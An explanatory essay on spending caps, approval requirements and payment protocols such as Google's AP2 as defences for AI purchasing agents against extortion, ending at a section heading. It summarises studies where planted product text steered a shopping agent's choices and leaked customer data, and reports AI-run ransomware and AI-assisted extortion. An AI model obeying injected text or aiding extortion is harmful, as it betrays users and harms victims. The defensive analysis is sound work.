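# Spending and Authority Limits on AI Agents as a Defence Against Extortion

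## Why being unable to pay can protect against threats

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, on somebody's behalf. People who let an agent spend money usually set a maximum amount, require a human to approve larger payments, or restrict whom the agent can pay. They do this mostly to contain mistakes and theft. The same limits might also affect extortion, because an extortionist needs a target who can pay.

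Suppose a firm's purchasing agent can spend up to $500, while the firm itself holds far more. A seller negotiating with the agent threatens to publish the firm's confidential order records unless it is paid. The seller may decide that $500 is not worth the trouble, or it may write to the finance director instead.

The firm in this case is the *principal*, the person or organisation the agent acts for and whose money it spends. A *threat* is an announcement that the threatener will do harm if the target refuses a demand, when the threatener would otherwise have no reason to do it. A *concession* is anything the target gives up to avert the harm, whether money, data, access or contract terms. A *commitment* is a step someone takes in advance that removes one of their options or leaves them worse off if they use it later.

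"Threat" here excludes warnings, a distinction the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, which he would otherwise not want to do, he is making a threat. An inability to pay can help only against threats. If the seller could profit by passing the order records to a rival, it would do so however little money the agent had.

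The forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* presents the same idea by ranking outcomes. The threatener most wants the target to surrender, but is worse off carrying out the threat than backing down or never making it. The target would rather not be threatened at all than surrender. A threatener with these preferences who expects no surrender has no reason to make the threat.

### Extortion, hard bargaining, robbery and fraud

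A hard but honest offer can look much like extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the two have the same payoff structure, in which the parties haggle over a sum that leaves both better off than the worst case. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the target gains from being known to be unable to agree. A firm gains from being unable to pay extortionists but goes without supplies if it cannot pay suppliers. A $500 cap that discourages the seller with the stolen-records demand also rules out buying a good product for $600.

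Courts may uphold an agreement made under pressure even when the weaker party had no reasonable alternative. In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Times Travel, a small business whose income came almost entirely from selling tickets to and from Pakistan, on flights that only one airline operated. During a dispute over unpaid commission, the airline cut the business's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice to end the arrangement, both of which its contract allowed. Times Travel signed away its claims to the commission in order to survive. Nobody disputed that it had no reasonable alternative, but the judges let the new contract stand because the airline's conduct was not reprehensible in the sense that earlier cases required. In *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, a US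 federal appeals court, similarly rejected small businesses' complaint that the review site Yelp had manipulated reviews to make them buy advertising. The court held that threatening economic harm to make someone pay for a legitimate service is not extortion unless that person already had a right to be free of the harm.

So a counterparty can lawfully apply considerable pressure, and whether being unable to pay protects against a threat does not depend on whether the threat is lawful. Times Travel made a concession without handing over any cash. If its directors had been unable to sign, that would have helped only if the airline did not want to end the contract anyway.

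The Third Circuit's model jury instructions, *Hobbs Act Extortion and Robbery (18 U.S.C. § 1951)*, follow the statute in distinguishing robbery from extortion by consent: a robber takes property against the owner's will, while an extortionist obtains it with consent induced by force or fear. The fear can be of purely economic harm. Fraud needs no fear, since the person who pays a fake invoice believes the money is owed. A spending cap limits the loss from fraud simply because less money can leave the account.

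Evidence about robbery is relevant to extortion because robbers also choose targets by what they can get from them, and many use threats to get it. In an example from Schelling that falls between the two crimes, a holdup man whose rich victim carries no cash can't profit unless he takes a hostage while he waits for payment, and even then he must convince people that he will return the hostage. The main difference here is time, since a street robber has minutes while someone who emails demands to a company can wait for weeks. If a robbery precedent suggests that carrying no cash deters robbers, it therefore probably overstates how well a limit on an AI agent protects against an extortionist who can wait.

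### How a bargainer gains by losing an option

Schelling argued that, contrary to common sense, having more money and more freedom of action often weakens a negotiator, because in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". His main illustration is a buyer who would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so he doesn't believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is his limit. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in total. The seller can see that the buyer would walk away, so he does best to accept $16,000. A forfeit of $1,000 would not have worked, because the buyer would still come out ahead at $17,000. The penalty has to exceed what the buyer would gain by breaking his commitment,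 which here is about $4,000.

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) extends the argument to threats with a small game. Each cell shows Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

If Row moves first and nobody makes threats, Row plays top, Column replies with left, and each gets 2. Column can do better by committing in advance to punish top by playing right, and to answer bottom with left. Row would then get 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so Row plays bottom and Column gets 3. Column never has to carry out the punishment, which would have reduced both players' payoffs from 2 to 0.

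If we delete the bottom row, Row can no longer give Column what Column wants. Column would get 0 from punishing top and 2 from playing left, and a threat can no longer win it anything better. Column therefore plays left, and Row gets 2 instead of 1 because it has lost an option. This result is purely theoretical and assumes that Column knows the row is gone and cares only about these payoffs.

One argument for making an agent unable to pay, rather than relying on it to refuse, is that inability is easier to believe. This came up in a debate on the discussion forum LessWrong, which a user called gwillen started with an example from a pizza shop. At a family-run shop, a customer who wants pepperoni when only the more expensive meat-lover's slice is left can ask for that slice at the pepperoni price and will probably get it. At a chain, the staff have no authority to haggle, so the customer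 pays the menu price. One reader objected that a consistent reasoner should not need such a device, because the owner could decline to haggle and customers should respond as they do to the powerless cashier. Another replied that the outcome depends on what the customer believes, and it is easier to believe that a cashier will not exceed her authority than that an owner will turn down a deal that still profits him.

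The reply seems right about people. A firm that announces "we never pay" may be bluffing, and a threatener can test it. It is easier to verify that an account holds only $500. The pizza chain example also shows that the advantage can be a by-product. The chain restricts its staff for ordinary management reasons, much as firms restrict their AI agents, and customers take no offence.

### What has to hold for the protection to work

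Being unable to pay protects a target only if the threatener knows about it before making the threat. As Schelling points out, it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives if the sender has already committed himself to the threat. A secret inability to pay is worse than none, because the threatener goes ahead in the belief that the target can pay and may then do the harm to protect a reputation, leaving both sides worse off.

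Being unable to pay also protects better when nobody can undo the inability in time. The house buyer's bet is weak in this respect because the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. Schelling concludes that such contractual commitments mostly "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". They work to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has little reason to give way.

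Finally, being unable to pay protects a target only if nobody else can pay on the target's behalf. A kidnap victim's inability to pay offers no protection, because kidnappers expect the family to pay. Schelling made the "perhaps impractical suggestion" of a law that would confine all of a victim's interested friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to negotiate with.

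### Three ways to lose the option to pay

The most direct method is to put the money out of reach. Schelling lists some drastic versions, such as having one's assets legally impounded or breaking the hand that signs the cheques, and some ordinary ones. A time lock on a bank vault keeps the staff from opening it before a set hour, even under threat. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock. These devices work well against robbery because the robber learns from the sign that the driver cannot open the lock, cannot wait for a time lock to open, and finds nobody else on the spot with a key. A kidnapper may be able to wait, and the authorities then have to stop everyone who might pay from doing so, as Italian authorities tried to do when they froze the funds of victims' families.

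Another method is to hand the decision to a delegate with fixed instructions. In Schelling's account, a bargaining agent strengthens the principal's position when the instructions are hard or impossible to change and the other side can see this. In his version of the house sale, a board of directors authorises its buyer to pay up to $16,000 and then cannot meet again for several months. An older example is a messenger who carries an offer so far from home that new orders cannot reach him before time runs out. Splitting the authority also works, as when a firm requires several signatures on a cheque so that no signatory can give in alone.

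A delegate's instructions can limit the subjects he may negotiate as well as the price. Schelling imagines two countries bargaining over tariffs on cheese and cars, and one wants to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's representatives have no authority even to consider other goods, it has to save that threat for another occasion. A delegate can therefore resist extortion if he lacks the authority to discuss the subject of the threat, however much he is allowed to spend.

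This protection works only if the agent cannot consult the principal on demand, as a commenter under gwillen's post pointed out. Software can meet a version of this condition. Harrenstein and colleagues note that when nobody can reprogram a software agent on the fly, its specification is itself a commitment. In experiments that offer some support, people bargaining through programmed agents behaved more fairly than people bargaining in person. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes such results as a sign that delegation works as a behavioural commitment, since participants cannot change course during the game. But fairness in a bargaining game differs from holding out against a threat, and the same review cites work in which delegation made people more selfish or readier to cheat.

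The remaining method is to make payment illegal. Schelling mentions that England once severely punished people for buying off the pirates who raided its coast. Pirates who expect to collect less have less reason to raid, so a law that seems cruel to victims can protect them. The British government wants to take the same approach to ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that attackers can demand payment. On 3 December 2026 the Cabinet Office, in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware cyber attacks* (2026), announced a plan to ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Ministers predict that criminals will not bother with attacks that bring in no money, but Parliament has yet to pass the ban.

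Under a ban, the hospital's board could still send the ransom and take the punishment. The law therefore resembles the house buyer's $5,000 bet more than a time lock, and it binds only if the punishment outweighs the harm that the attacker threatens. It also covers only the organisations it names. Other medium and large organisations will only have to report attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, explains that officials dropped an earlier idea of requiring victims to get a licence before paying, and that companies will disclose a payment only after making it. An ordinary firm like the one with the purchasing agent would remain free to pay.

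### Where an AI agent's limit fits

The $500 limit on that agent resembles the first two methods because it puts most of the firm's money beyond the agent's reach and makes the agent a delegate with fixed instructions. If the agent were the only party the seller could deal with, Schelling's argument would apply almost unchanged.

But the firm keeps the money and an *override*, the power to raise or remove the limit after someone has made a threat. Schelling's board could not meet for months, whereas a finance director can change a setting in a minute. People who build and test agents assume that agents and their principals can stay in contact. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that negotiate for a simulated user, one threshold sets what the agent may accept alone and another sets what it must ask about. In 30% of situations, the user tightens these limits partway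 through. The test measures how faithfully agents serve their users, and all the changes in it are towards more caution. In practice, a principal who can tighten a limit by sending a message can usually loosen it the same way.

Schelling observed that the secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because secrecy is compulsory. If a voter could choose to prove how he had voted, a thug could demand the proof. An override on the agent's limit exposes the firm in the same way, since the seller can demand that the finance director use it. How well the limit protects against extortion then depends on whether the seller can reach someone who can override it, and on how that person responds to the demand.

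## How limits on AI agents are set and enforced

The firm with the purchasing agent could set its $500 limit with its card provider, or it could write "never spend more than $500" in the agent's instructions. If the card provider enforces the limit, a seller who wants more has to reach someone at the firm who can change it. If the limit is only an instruction, the seller may have more success arguing with the agent.

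### Caps, approvals and permissions

A *spending cap* is the most an agent can pay per transaction, per period or in total. An *approval requirement* allows certain payments or actions only after a human, or a second party, agrees. A *restricted permission* limits which actions an agent can take, whom it can pay, and which data or accounts it can use. Principals often combine these limits.

| Limit | Who sets it | What enforces it | Who can change it |
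|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment or per month | The principal, in a card, wallet or agent app | The card issuer or wallet declines larger payments | The principal, often within a minute |
| Prepaid balance | Whoever funds the account | The account holds no more money | Anyone able to top it up |
| Single-use card | The principal or the card provider | The issuer declines a second charge | The principal, by requesting another card |
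| Approval requirement | The principal, sometimes a merchant or card issuer | Payment software holds the payment until someone agrees | The principal, by approving or by moving the threshold |
| Allowed payees, categories or accounts | The principal or a firm's administrator | The wallet, the merchant or the system that holds the data | The principal or administrator |

Visa's scheme for AI agents is a typical example. VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card* describes users setting spending limits and merchant categories, for example by asking an assistant to book a flight to Cancún for under $500. The agent receives a token, a substitute for the real card number. According to Visa's developer documentation, the cardholder authenticates the instruction to the agent and can later update or cancel it. In *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*,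 a guide to building on Visa's scheme by the payments company Basis Theory, the cardholder confirms the card and the spending rules before the agent gets a usable credential.

A cap on each payment does not limit the total, because an agent can pay $500 many times. A related problem arises when caps apply to each payee separately, as they can at the payments provider Dakota, because each new payee increases the total the agent can spend. According to its documentation, Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule also has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments. That ceiling limits how much someone could collect by using several accounts. Removing a payee does not require a ceiling, since it can only reduce what the agent may spend.

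In some systems, an approval can lift one limit but not another. Covenant's *Security model*, the documentation of a small payments project, says that when a payment exceeds only the per-request limit, the agent pauses and asks its human principal to approve that payment once or cancel it. These approvals cannot take total spending above a budget that a blockchain enforces. Most limits bind only the agent, but this budget also binds the principal. It covers only the money in it, so a principal under threat could still pay from another account.

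### Limits outside the model and limits in the prompt

An AI agent consists of a language model, which reads text and proposes actions, and ordinary software, which carries the actions out. A limit outside the model is built into that software or set at the bank. The software refuses any proposed payment above the cap, whatever led the model to propose it. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates*, the documentation of one such tool, describes a ledger of what the agent has already spent on a task. The tool adds each new payment to that amount and refuses it if the total would exceed the cap. No language model takes part in the decision. A principal can withdraw the agent's authority by adding a signed entry to a list, and an entry signed with the wrong key has no effect.

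An instruction in a prompt limits an agent only when the model follows it. A page on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, offers the same spending check as a plugin and as written rules. On platforms that support plugins, the vendor's plugin intercepts the agent's payments and blocks any that have not passed the check. For other platforms, the vendor supplies rules headed "mandatory" but warns that nothing enforces them, because the agent has to run the check voluntarily before every transaction.

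Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents, enforces limits outside the model because its designers do not trust the model to resist manipulation. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text that a model reads and then acts on. It therefore treats every AI agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

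An extortion demand reaches the model as text that it reads while deciding what to do, so a limit meant to withstand threats should be enforced outside the model. If an agent is told to spend no more than $500 but holds a card with a $20,000 limit, it can still pay more than $500, and a threatener can try to make it do so.

### One payment under Google's protocol

Google published AP2 in 2025 so that agents, merchants and wallets from different companies could handle agents' purchases in the same way. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that the agent completes while the user is away. The protocol was still mostly a specification that summer. In *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis from August, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment and had to build their own to test.

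AP2 relies on *mandates*, digitally signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The signature lets other parties check who approved the record and whether anyone has altered it since. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the wallet, the card network and the company that processes the merchant's payments. The merchant therefore does not normally see the spending cap, which is in the payment mandate.

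If the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs the checkout, which fixes the items and the price. A screen that no AI controls, which AP2 calls the Trusted Surface, shows the user the final checkout and payment mandates. The user approves both, for example with a fingerprint. The wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for that purchase, and the merchant checks the checkout mandate against the cart before charging. The user's approval is the main safeguard in this mode, since no money moves until the user has seen the final amount.

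If the user is absent, the limits have to be in the mandates. AP2's *Payment Mandate* contains a worked example in which the user lets an agent spend up to $200 at one named merchant within one hour. The matching checkout mandate allows one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The purchase then goes through these steps:

1. The agent drafts an *open* checkout mandate and an *open* payment mandate, which contain conditions in place of a final purchase. The Trusted Surface shows them to the user, who approves them. The signed mandates name the agent's own cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
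2. The user leaves. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs a checkout for that pair at that price.
3. The agent writes *closed* mandates for this exact purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the items or the price.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet. The wallet checks that $199 is within the $200 cap, that the merchant is on the list and that the hour has not run out. It then releases a payment token.
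5. The agent passes the token and both checkout mandates to the merchant, who checks that the sneakers are what the user allowed and starts the payment.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and sends out a signed receipt.

The agent signs the final purchase, but its signature is valid only because the user signed the conditions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core of the specification, requires every check to run in ordinary deterministic code, even at a wallet or merchant that uses AI for other things. The wallet would therefore reject a $250 payment that exceeded the user's limit, whatever reason the agent gave. A purchase also fails if a mandate contains a type of condition that the checking party does not recognise.

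Users can also restrict which cards the agent may use, allow a payment only between certain dates, or let the agent repeat a purchase every month up to a total budget. A wallet can enforce a cap on one payment by comparing the amount with the cap, but to enforce a budget, someone has to keep a running total of what the agent has already spent under the same mandate.

Nobody can edit a signed mandate, but the user can sign a new one. The AP2 specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and advises agent providers to let users manage the ones still active. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a competing proposal, objects that AP2 has no way to cut off a compromised agent while it is running. It uses the earlier version's terms to describe AP2, and short expiry times now reduce the problem without removing it. For extortion, controls on raising a limit matter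 more than the ability to cut off an agent, because a threatener wants the limit raised. AP2 has no waiting period or second signature for a user who approves a larger mandate.

In one variant of the protocol, the company that supplies the agent holds the signing key and signs after the user approves. The company has to prevent the agent from accessing the key, because an agent that could sign open mandates could set its own limits.

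If a merchant is unsure that it can meet the conditions, perhaps because the user did not name a specific product, it can also return an error that requires the user to approve the purchase in person. The designers meant this to prevent mistaken orders, but it also lets a merchant who is making threats bring the user into the transaction.

### Mastercard's version

Mastercard developed a similar scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google and announced it on 5 March 2026. It creates a tamper-resistant record of who authorised the agent, what they asked for, and what the agent and merchant then did (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). Its conditions are nearly the same as AP2's. Borthwick's draft internet standard, which builds on the scheme, lists conditions on the checkout (allowed merchants and items) and on the payment (allowed payees, amount ranges, budgets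 and repeat payments). When an agent buys alone, the merchant can use the record to judge whether to ask for further confirmation, so here too the other side of the transaction can bring in the human.

Mastercard runs the network that carries the payment, so it can attach limits to the card credential itself. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* describes tokens with programmable controls on individual transactions, and purchase data that include transaction limits and the period in which they apply. Merchants can use these data as an audit trail, so they may learn more about the agent's limit than they would under AP2.

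Neither scheme can enforce everything a customer asks for. Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce*, a guide from a payments company that Visa owns, gives the example of a customer who wants black running shoes in size 10.5 with good ratings, for no more than $150. A wallet can enforce the price limit, but the agent has to judge whether the ratings are good enough, and a seller can influence that judgement. Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, a copy of the project's own description, likewise says that software can enforce quantities, while descriptive fields only provide context.

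### What a valid signature proves

Two security studies tested these protections, and both found that someone can manipulate a purchase without forging anything. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on the earlier version of AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. In ten more, a simulated dishonest merchant had planted text in a product description, and the agent ranked that product first every time. Six of those rankings plainly contradicted what the user had asked for. In another ten trials, a simulated malicious user obtained a different customer's data twice, and the mandates stayed valid throughout all three sets of trials.

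The samples are small and the model is old, so the rates may be quite different for current agents. The study measured rankings, not completed purchases, and a user of that version still had to approve the cart. But the planted text changed the agent's choice before there was anything to sign, so a stronger signature would not have helped. Debi and colleagues conclude that safeguards on sensitive actions have to operate outside the model's reasoning.

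The August analysis of version 0.2 is much broader. Aviv and colleagues divided a transaction into five phases, from setting up keys to storing receipts, and considered five ways a company might deploy the protocol. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight of them high in at least one deployment, and demonstrated those eight, along with defences, on their own test system. They assumed that the cryptography works and that developers follow AP2's rules for it. They concluded that a valid signature does not by itself show that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, because someone may have manipulated the information the agent used to prepare it.

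The ratings need some care. Manipulating what the agent reads before anyone signs, for example, scored 7.2 out of 10, just above the threshold of 7.0 for a high rating. The formula averages a standard severity score, here 8.3, with a score for traits of AI agents such as autonomy and unpredictability, here 6.5. It then takes off 3% because the evidence comes from demonstrations and not from attacks on working systems:

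(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

It also assumes that the company running the system has added no defences of its own. The risk in a careful deployment would be lower than the number given.

A numerical cap is harder for an attacker to subvert than the agent's choices. According to Google's documentation, a manipulated agent may buy the wrong thing, but the conditions in the mandate limit the loss. In the sneaker example, an agent under an attacker's influence could still spend no more than $200, and only at the named merchant. The weakness is that the agent drafts those conditions. Aviv and colleagues list, as one possible aim of an attacker, getting the user to sign a mandate that allows more merchants than the user intended. The protection therefore depends on the user reading what the Trusted Surface shows.

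### What the designers meant to prevent

According to Google's documentation, AP2 is meant to prove that the user authorised a purchase, show that the agent's request reflects what the user wanted and not a model's mistake, and settle who is accountable when something goes wrong. The documentation's list of threats covers altered checkouts and payments, stolen payment credentials, manipulated product searches and agents that spend the same authorisation twice. Spending caps also address simple overspending, such as when a user asks for two concert tickets but no more than $1,000. Fourez presents Verifiable Intent as a way to show that agents followed instructions, distinguish legitimate purchases from fraud and resolve disputes.

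Neither Google's documentation nor Fourez's announcement mentions extortion, and it is not among the six attacker goals in Aviv and colleagues' analysis. An extortionist could threaten to carry out two of those goals, exposing confidential data and blocking authorised payments, but the analysis treats them only as harms, not as threats.

Judging from the specification rather than a test, a payment made under threat would pass AP2's checks. Suppose the seller frightens the firm's finance director into approving a $20,000 payment. The director's signature is genuine, the amount is within the new mandate, and the director has decided to make the payment. AP2's designers hold that the user must always have ultimate authority over the agent, so the protocol has no equivalent of Schelling's board that could not meet for months.

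## What the threatener gains when the agent's spending is capped

The seller with the firm's order records can threaten the purchasing agent or threaten the finance director directly. The agent's cap deters the seller only if neither threat has a large enough expected gain to justify making it.

### What a threat against the agent is worth

Models of ransomware usually start from the attacker's profit. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) adds up the ransoms from every victim willing to pay the amount demanded, then subtracts the cost of handling each payment and the fixed cost of running the malware. For a single threat against an AI agent, we need these quantities:

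- D, the amount the threatener demands
- B, the agent's spending cap
- a, the chance that the agent pays a demand within its cap
- c, the cost of making the threat
- x, the chance that the threatener carries out a threat the agent has refused
- k, what carrying it out costs the threatener

The threat is then worth, on average:

**a × min(D, B) − c − (1 − a) × x × k**

The first term is the expected payment. An agent can't pay more than its cap, so a threatener who knows the cap lowers the demand to fit and collects the smaller of D and B. The last term covers refusals. Carrying out a threat takes work and can increase the risk of arrest. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott point out in *Kidnapping model* that the authorities usually try harder to catch a kidnapper who has killed the hostage than one who released the hostage for a ransom.

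Suppose the agent would give in 30% of the time (a = 0.3), the threat costs $40 to make, the seller carries out one refused threat in five (x = 0.2) at a cost of $50, and the demand is $20,000. These numbers are purely illustrative. Without a cap, the threat is worth

0.3 × 20,000 − 40 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 50 = $5,953

and with a $500 cap it is worth

0.3 × 500 − 40 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 50 = $103.

The cap removes about 98% of the seller's expected gain, but the threat is still profitable. It becomes unprofitable only if the cap is below about $157, because 30% of $157 is about $47, which equals the expected costs.

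The calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to pay $500 as $20,000. An agent might well be more willing to pay the smaller sum, because $500 can seem a good price for avoiding a serious leak. If the cap raised the chance of payment to 60%, the threat would be worth $256 to the threatener, and the firm would need a cap below $73 to make the threat unprofitable.

### What a threat against the principal is worth

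Threatening the finance director has a similar formula. Let q be the chance of reaching the principal and being paid, and t the cost of trying:

**q × D − t − (1 − q) × x × k**

The cap, B, does not appear in this formula. Suppose the seller has only a 2% chance of getting the $20,000 from the director, and finding the right person and writing a convincing demand costs $150. The threat is still worth about $240:

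0.02 × 20,000 − 150 − 0.98 × 0.2 × 50 ≈ $240

Deterrence requires both values to be zero or less. If the firm cut its agent's cap from $500 to $100, threatening the agent would no longer be profitable, but the seller would still have a reason to write to the director. To remove that reason, the firm would have to reduce the chance of payment from 2% to below 0.8%. These formulas can't show whether real threateners move from capped targets to the people with the money.

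The seller can also try both threats, demanding $500 from the agent and approaching the director only if the agent refuses. This is worth 0.3 × 500 − 40 + 0.7 × 240, or about $278, which is more than either threat is worth alone.

The cap still reduces the value of trying both from about $6,128 (0.3 × 20,000 − 40 + 0.7 × 240) to $278. That matters if the threatener has to spend money before it has anything to threaten with. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. If breaking into the firm's systems costs $1,000, a threatener would do it for $6,128 but not for $278. If the same break-in method works against ten firms with $500 agents, however, threatening all ten agents just covers the cost.

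A spending cap mainly deters a threatener who wants money, faces high costs per victim, and has little hope that the principal will pay. It does much less to deter one who already holds the firm's records, as the seller does, or who can spread the cost over many firms.

### How low the cap has to be

Setting the first formula to zero gives the break-even cap, below which a threat against the agent loses money:

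**B = (c + (1 − a) × x × k) / a**

With the same illustrative figures for x and k, the result depends heavily on how often the agent gives in:

| Chance that the agent pays | Break-even cap if a threat costs $40 | Break-even cap if a threat costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $73 | $8 |
| 30% | $157 | $27 |
| 5% | $990 | $210 |
| 1% | $4,990 | $1,090 |

Making an agent better at refusing can therefore be as effective as lowering its cap. If an agent pays only 5% of the time, a threat that costs $40 to make is unprofitable even with a $500 cap. If the threat costs $1, the agent would need a cap of $210 or a lower chance of paying.

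If the threatener can bluff, the firm needs a lower cap to make extortion unprofitable. In the $1 case with a 30% chance of payment, $7 of the threatener's $8 in expected costs comes from carrying out refused threats. A threatener who never carries them out saves that $7, and the break-even cap falls from $27 to about $3. This assumes that the agent can't tell a bluff from a real threat.

A purchasing agent with a $27 cap is nearly useless. The firm could give the agent a low cap for new payees and a higher one for established suppliers. This would stop most strangers from collecting much, but it would do little about the seller, who is already a supplier.

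In The Conversation, Shortland, who wrote a book on the ransom business, explains that companies with kidnap insurance receive coaching in how to haggle the ransom down to near the break-even level, where it just about covers what the kidnappers spent on the abduction and the negotiation. Professional negotiators can learn something about those costs by holding out and watching how the kidnappers respond. But a firm has to set its agent's cap before it knows who will threaten it, and a cap that suits an attacker with high costs will be too high for one with low costs.

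### Cheaper attacks call for lower caps

The fall from $40 to $1 in the example represents the effect of automation. There is good evidence that AI is making attacks cheaper, though little of it concerns threats against agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-driven attacks increase since September. In its post of 24 November, the agency attributed the increase to freely available hacking software combined with cheap AI models. These tools work faster than unaided humans, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale, but they exploit only familiar weaknesses and are easy to detect. The agency was describing cyberattacks in general and did not estimate the cost of an extortion attempt, so this evidence supports a lower c but not a specific value.

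The research prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) cost about $0.70 for each full automated run, at the rates OpenAI then charged for GPT-5. Replacing $40 with $0.70 in the formula would lower the break-even cap from $157 to about $26. But a laboratory run leaves out some of a criminal's costs, such as collecting and laundering the money.

Finding something to threaten people with has also become cheap. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from about 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. Without human help, one model found sensitive material that a blackmailer could use, including evidence of an executive's affair. With the cheapest models, searching all the emails for passwords and card numbers cost $60 to $100, or less than a dollar per employee. Conventional software did the same search for $1.50 but found about half as many passwords and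 raised more false alarms. The researchers argue that attackers used to choose between studying one rich victim closely and treating millions alike, and that cheap models let them do both.

Criminals have already automated much of this work. In July 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reported what the security company Sysdig presented as the first ransomware attack an AI agent planned and carried out without human direction. A year earlier, a criminal used Anthropic's Claude to extort at least 17 organisations with stolen data, with demands of $75,000 to $500,000 (The Japan Times, 2025). Claude analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, according to Anthropic's account in *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (Security Boulevard, 2025).

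In that second case, a threatener who has read the firm's accounts knows what the firm can afford and will probably base the demand, D, on that, whatever the agent's cap is.

Low costs do not guarantee that many people will start threatening agents. In *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, Lyne and MacColl argued that cybercriminals usually innovate because an old source of income has closed, and much less often because new technology has appeared. If they are right, cheap attack tools alone may change less than the formula implies. But an effective cap closes a source of income, so it could push threateners to find ways around it.

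### Small demands, made many times

One obvious way around a cap is to ask for less and ask again. Suppose the agent has a daily cap of $100. A single demand for $100 loses the threatener $17 on average, using the same numbers as before, so the cap looks low enough. But suppose that an agent that gives in once will give in every day for a month, and that repeating the demand costs nothing. The threat is then worth

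0.3 × 100 × 30 − 40 − 7 = $853.

The figure to compare with the break-even cap is the total a threatener can collect before someone notices, which here is $3,000.

Kidnappers already exploit daily limits. Shortland describes "express kidnaps", in which the victim withdraws as much cash as possible from a machine shortly before midnight and again just after. Banks commonly reset withdrawal limits at midnight, so this timing can let the kidnapper take two days' limits.

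A cap on each agent has the same weakness if the firm runs many agents. Suppose a firm has 200 agents that can each spend $100 in total. If each threat costs $40 to make, threatening them isn't worthwhile, but if it costs $1, each agent is worth $22 to the threatener, or $4,400 for all 200. If the agents use the same model, a message that works on one will probably work on others, so the threatener can test the wording on a few before contacting the rest.

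The firm can reduce both problems with a total budget for each task and a shared ceiling on what all its agents may pay any one payee. Dakota requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee, which does part of this, though the requirement is meant to limit spending generally. Under a shared ceiling on all payments, however, one agent that pays a threatener uses up money the others need.

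Extortion of humans shows that small payments are enough to attract threats when threats are cheap to make. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) examined 4.3 million spam emails whose senders falsely claimed to have compromising videos of the recipients. They demanded an average of $745 in English and $249 in Spanish. The study traced roughly 2,300 Bitcoin payments, worth about $1.3 million over 11 months. It estimated that sending the emails cost $110,000 if the senders rented a network of hijacked computers at the usual price.

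That is about $48 in sending costs for each victim who paid. If every payment had been capped at $50, the campaign would still have roughly broken even. The estimate leaves out the cost of writing the emails and cashing out the Bitcoin, but it also counts only the payments the researchers could trace.

People with little money are also threatened individually. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, describes offenders who obtain intimate images and threaten to publish them. Offenders may begin with a large demand, then negotiate because teenage victims usually have little or no money. Minors may pay only $10 to $50, while adults typically pay $500 to $2,500. Offenders often demand more after the first payment, and some children steal from relatives to pay them.

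People feel shame and fear in ways that may have no equivalent in an AI agent, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often an agent would pay. They are better evidence about threateners, who evidently find sums well below many agents' caps worth pursuing. Offenders in these cases can also collect from a child's relatives, so they aren't limited to what is in the child's own account.

### Why a cap can beat both a ban and free payment

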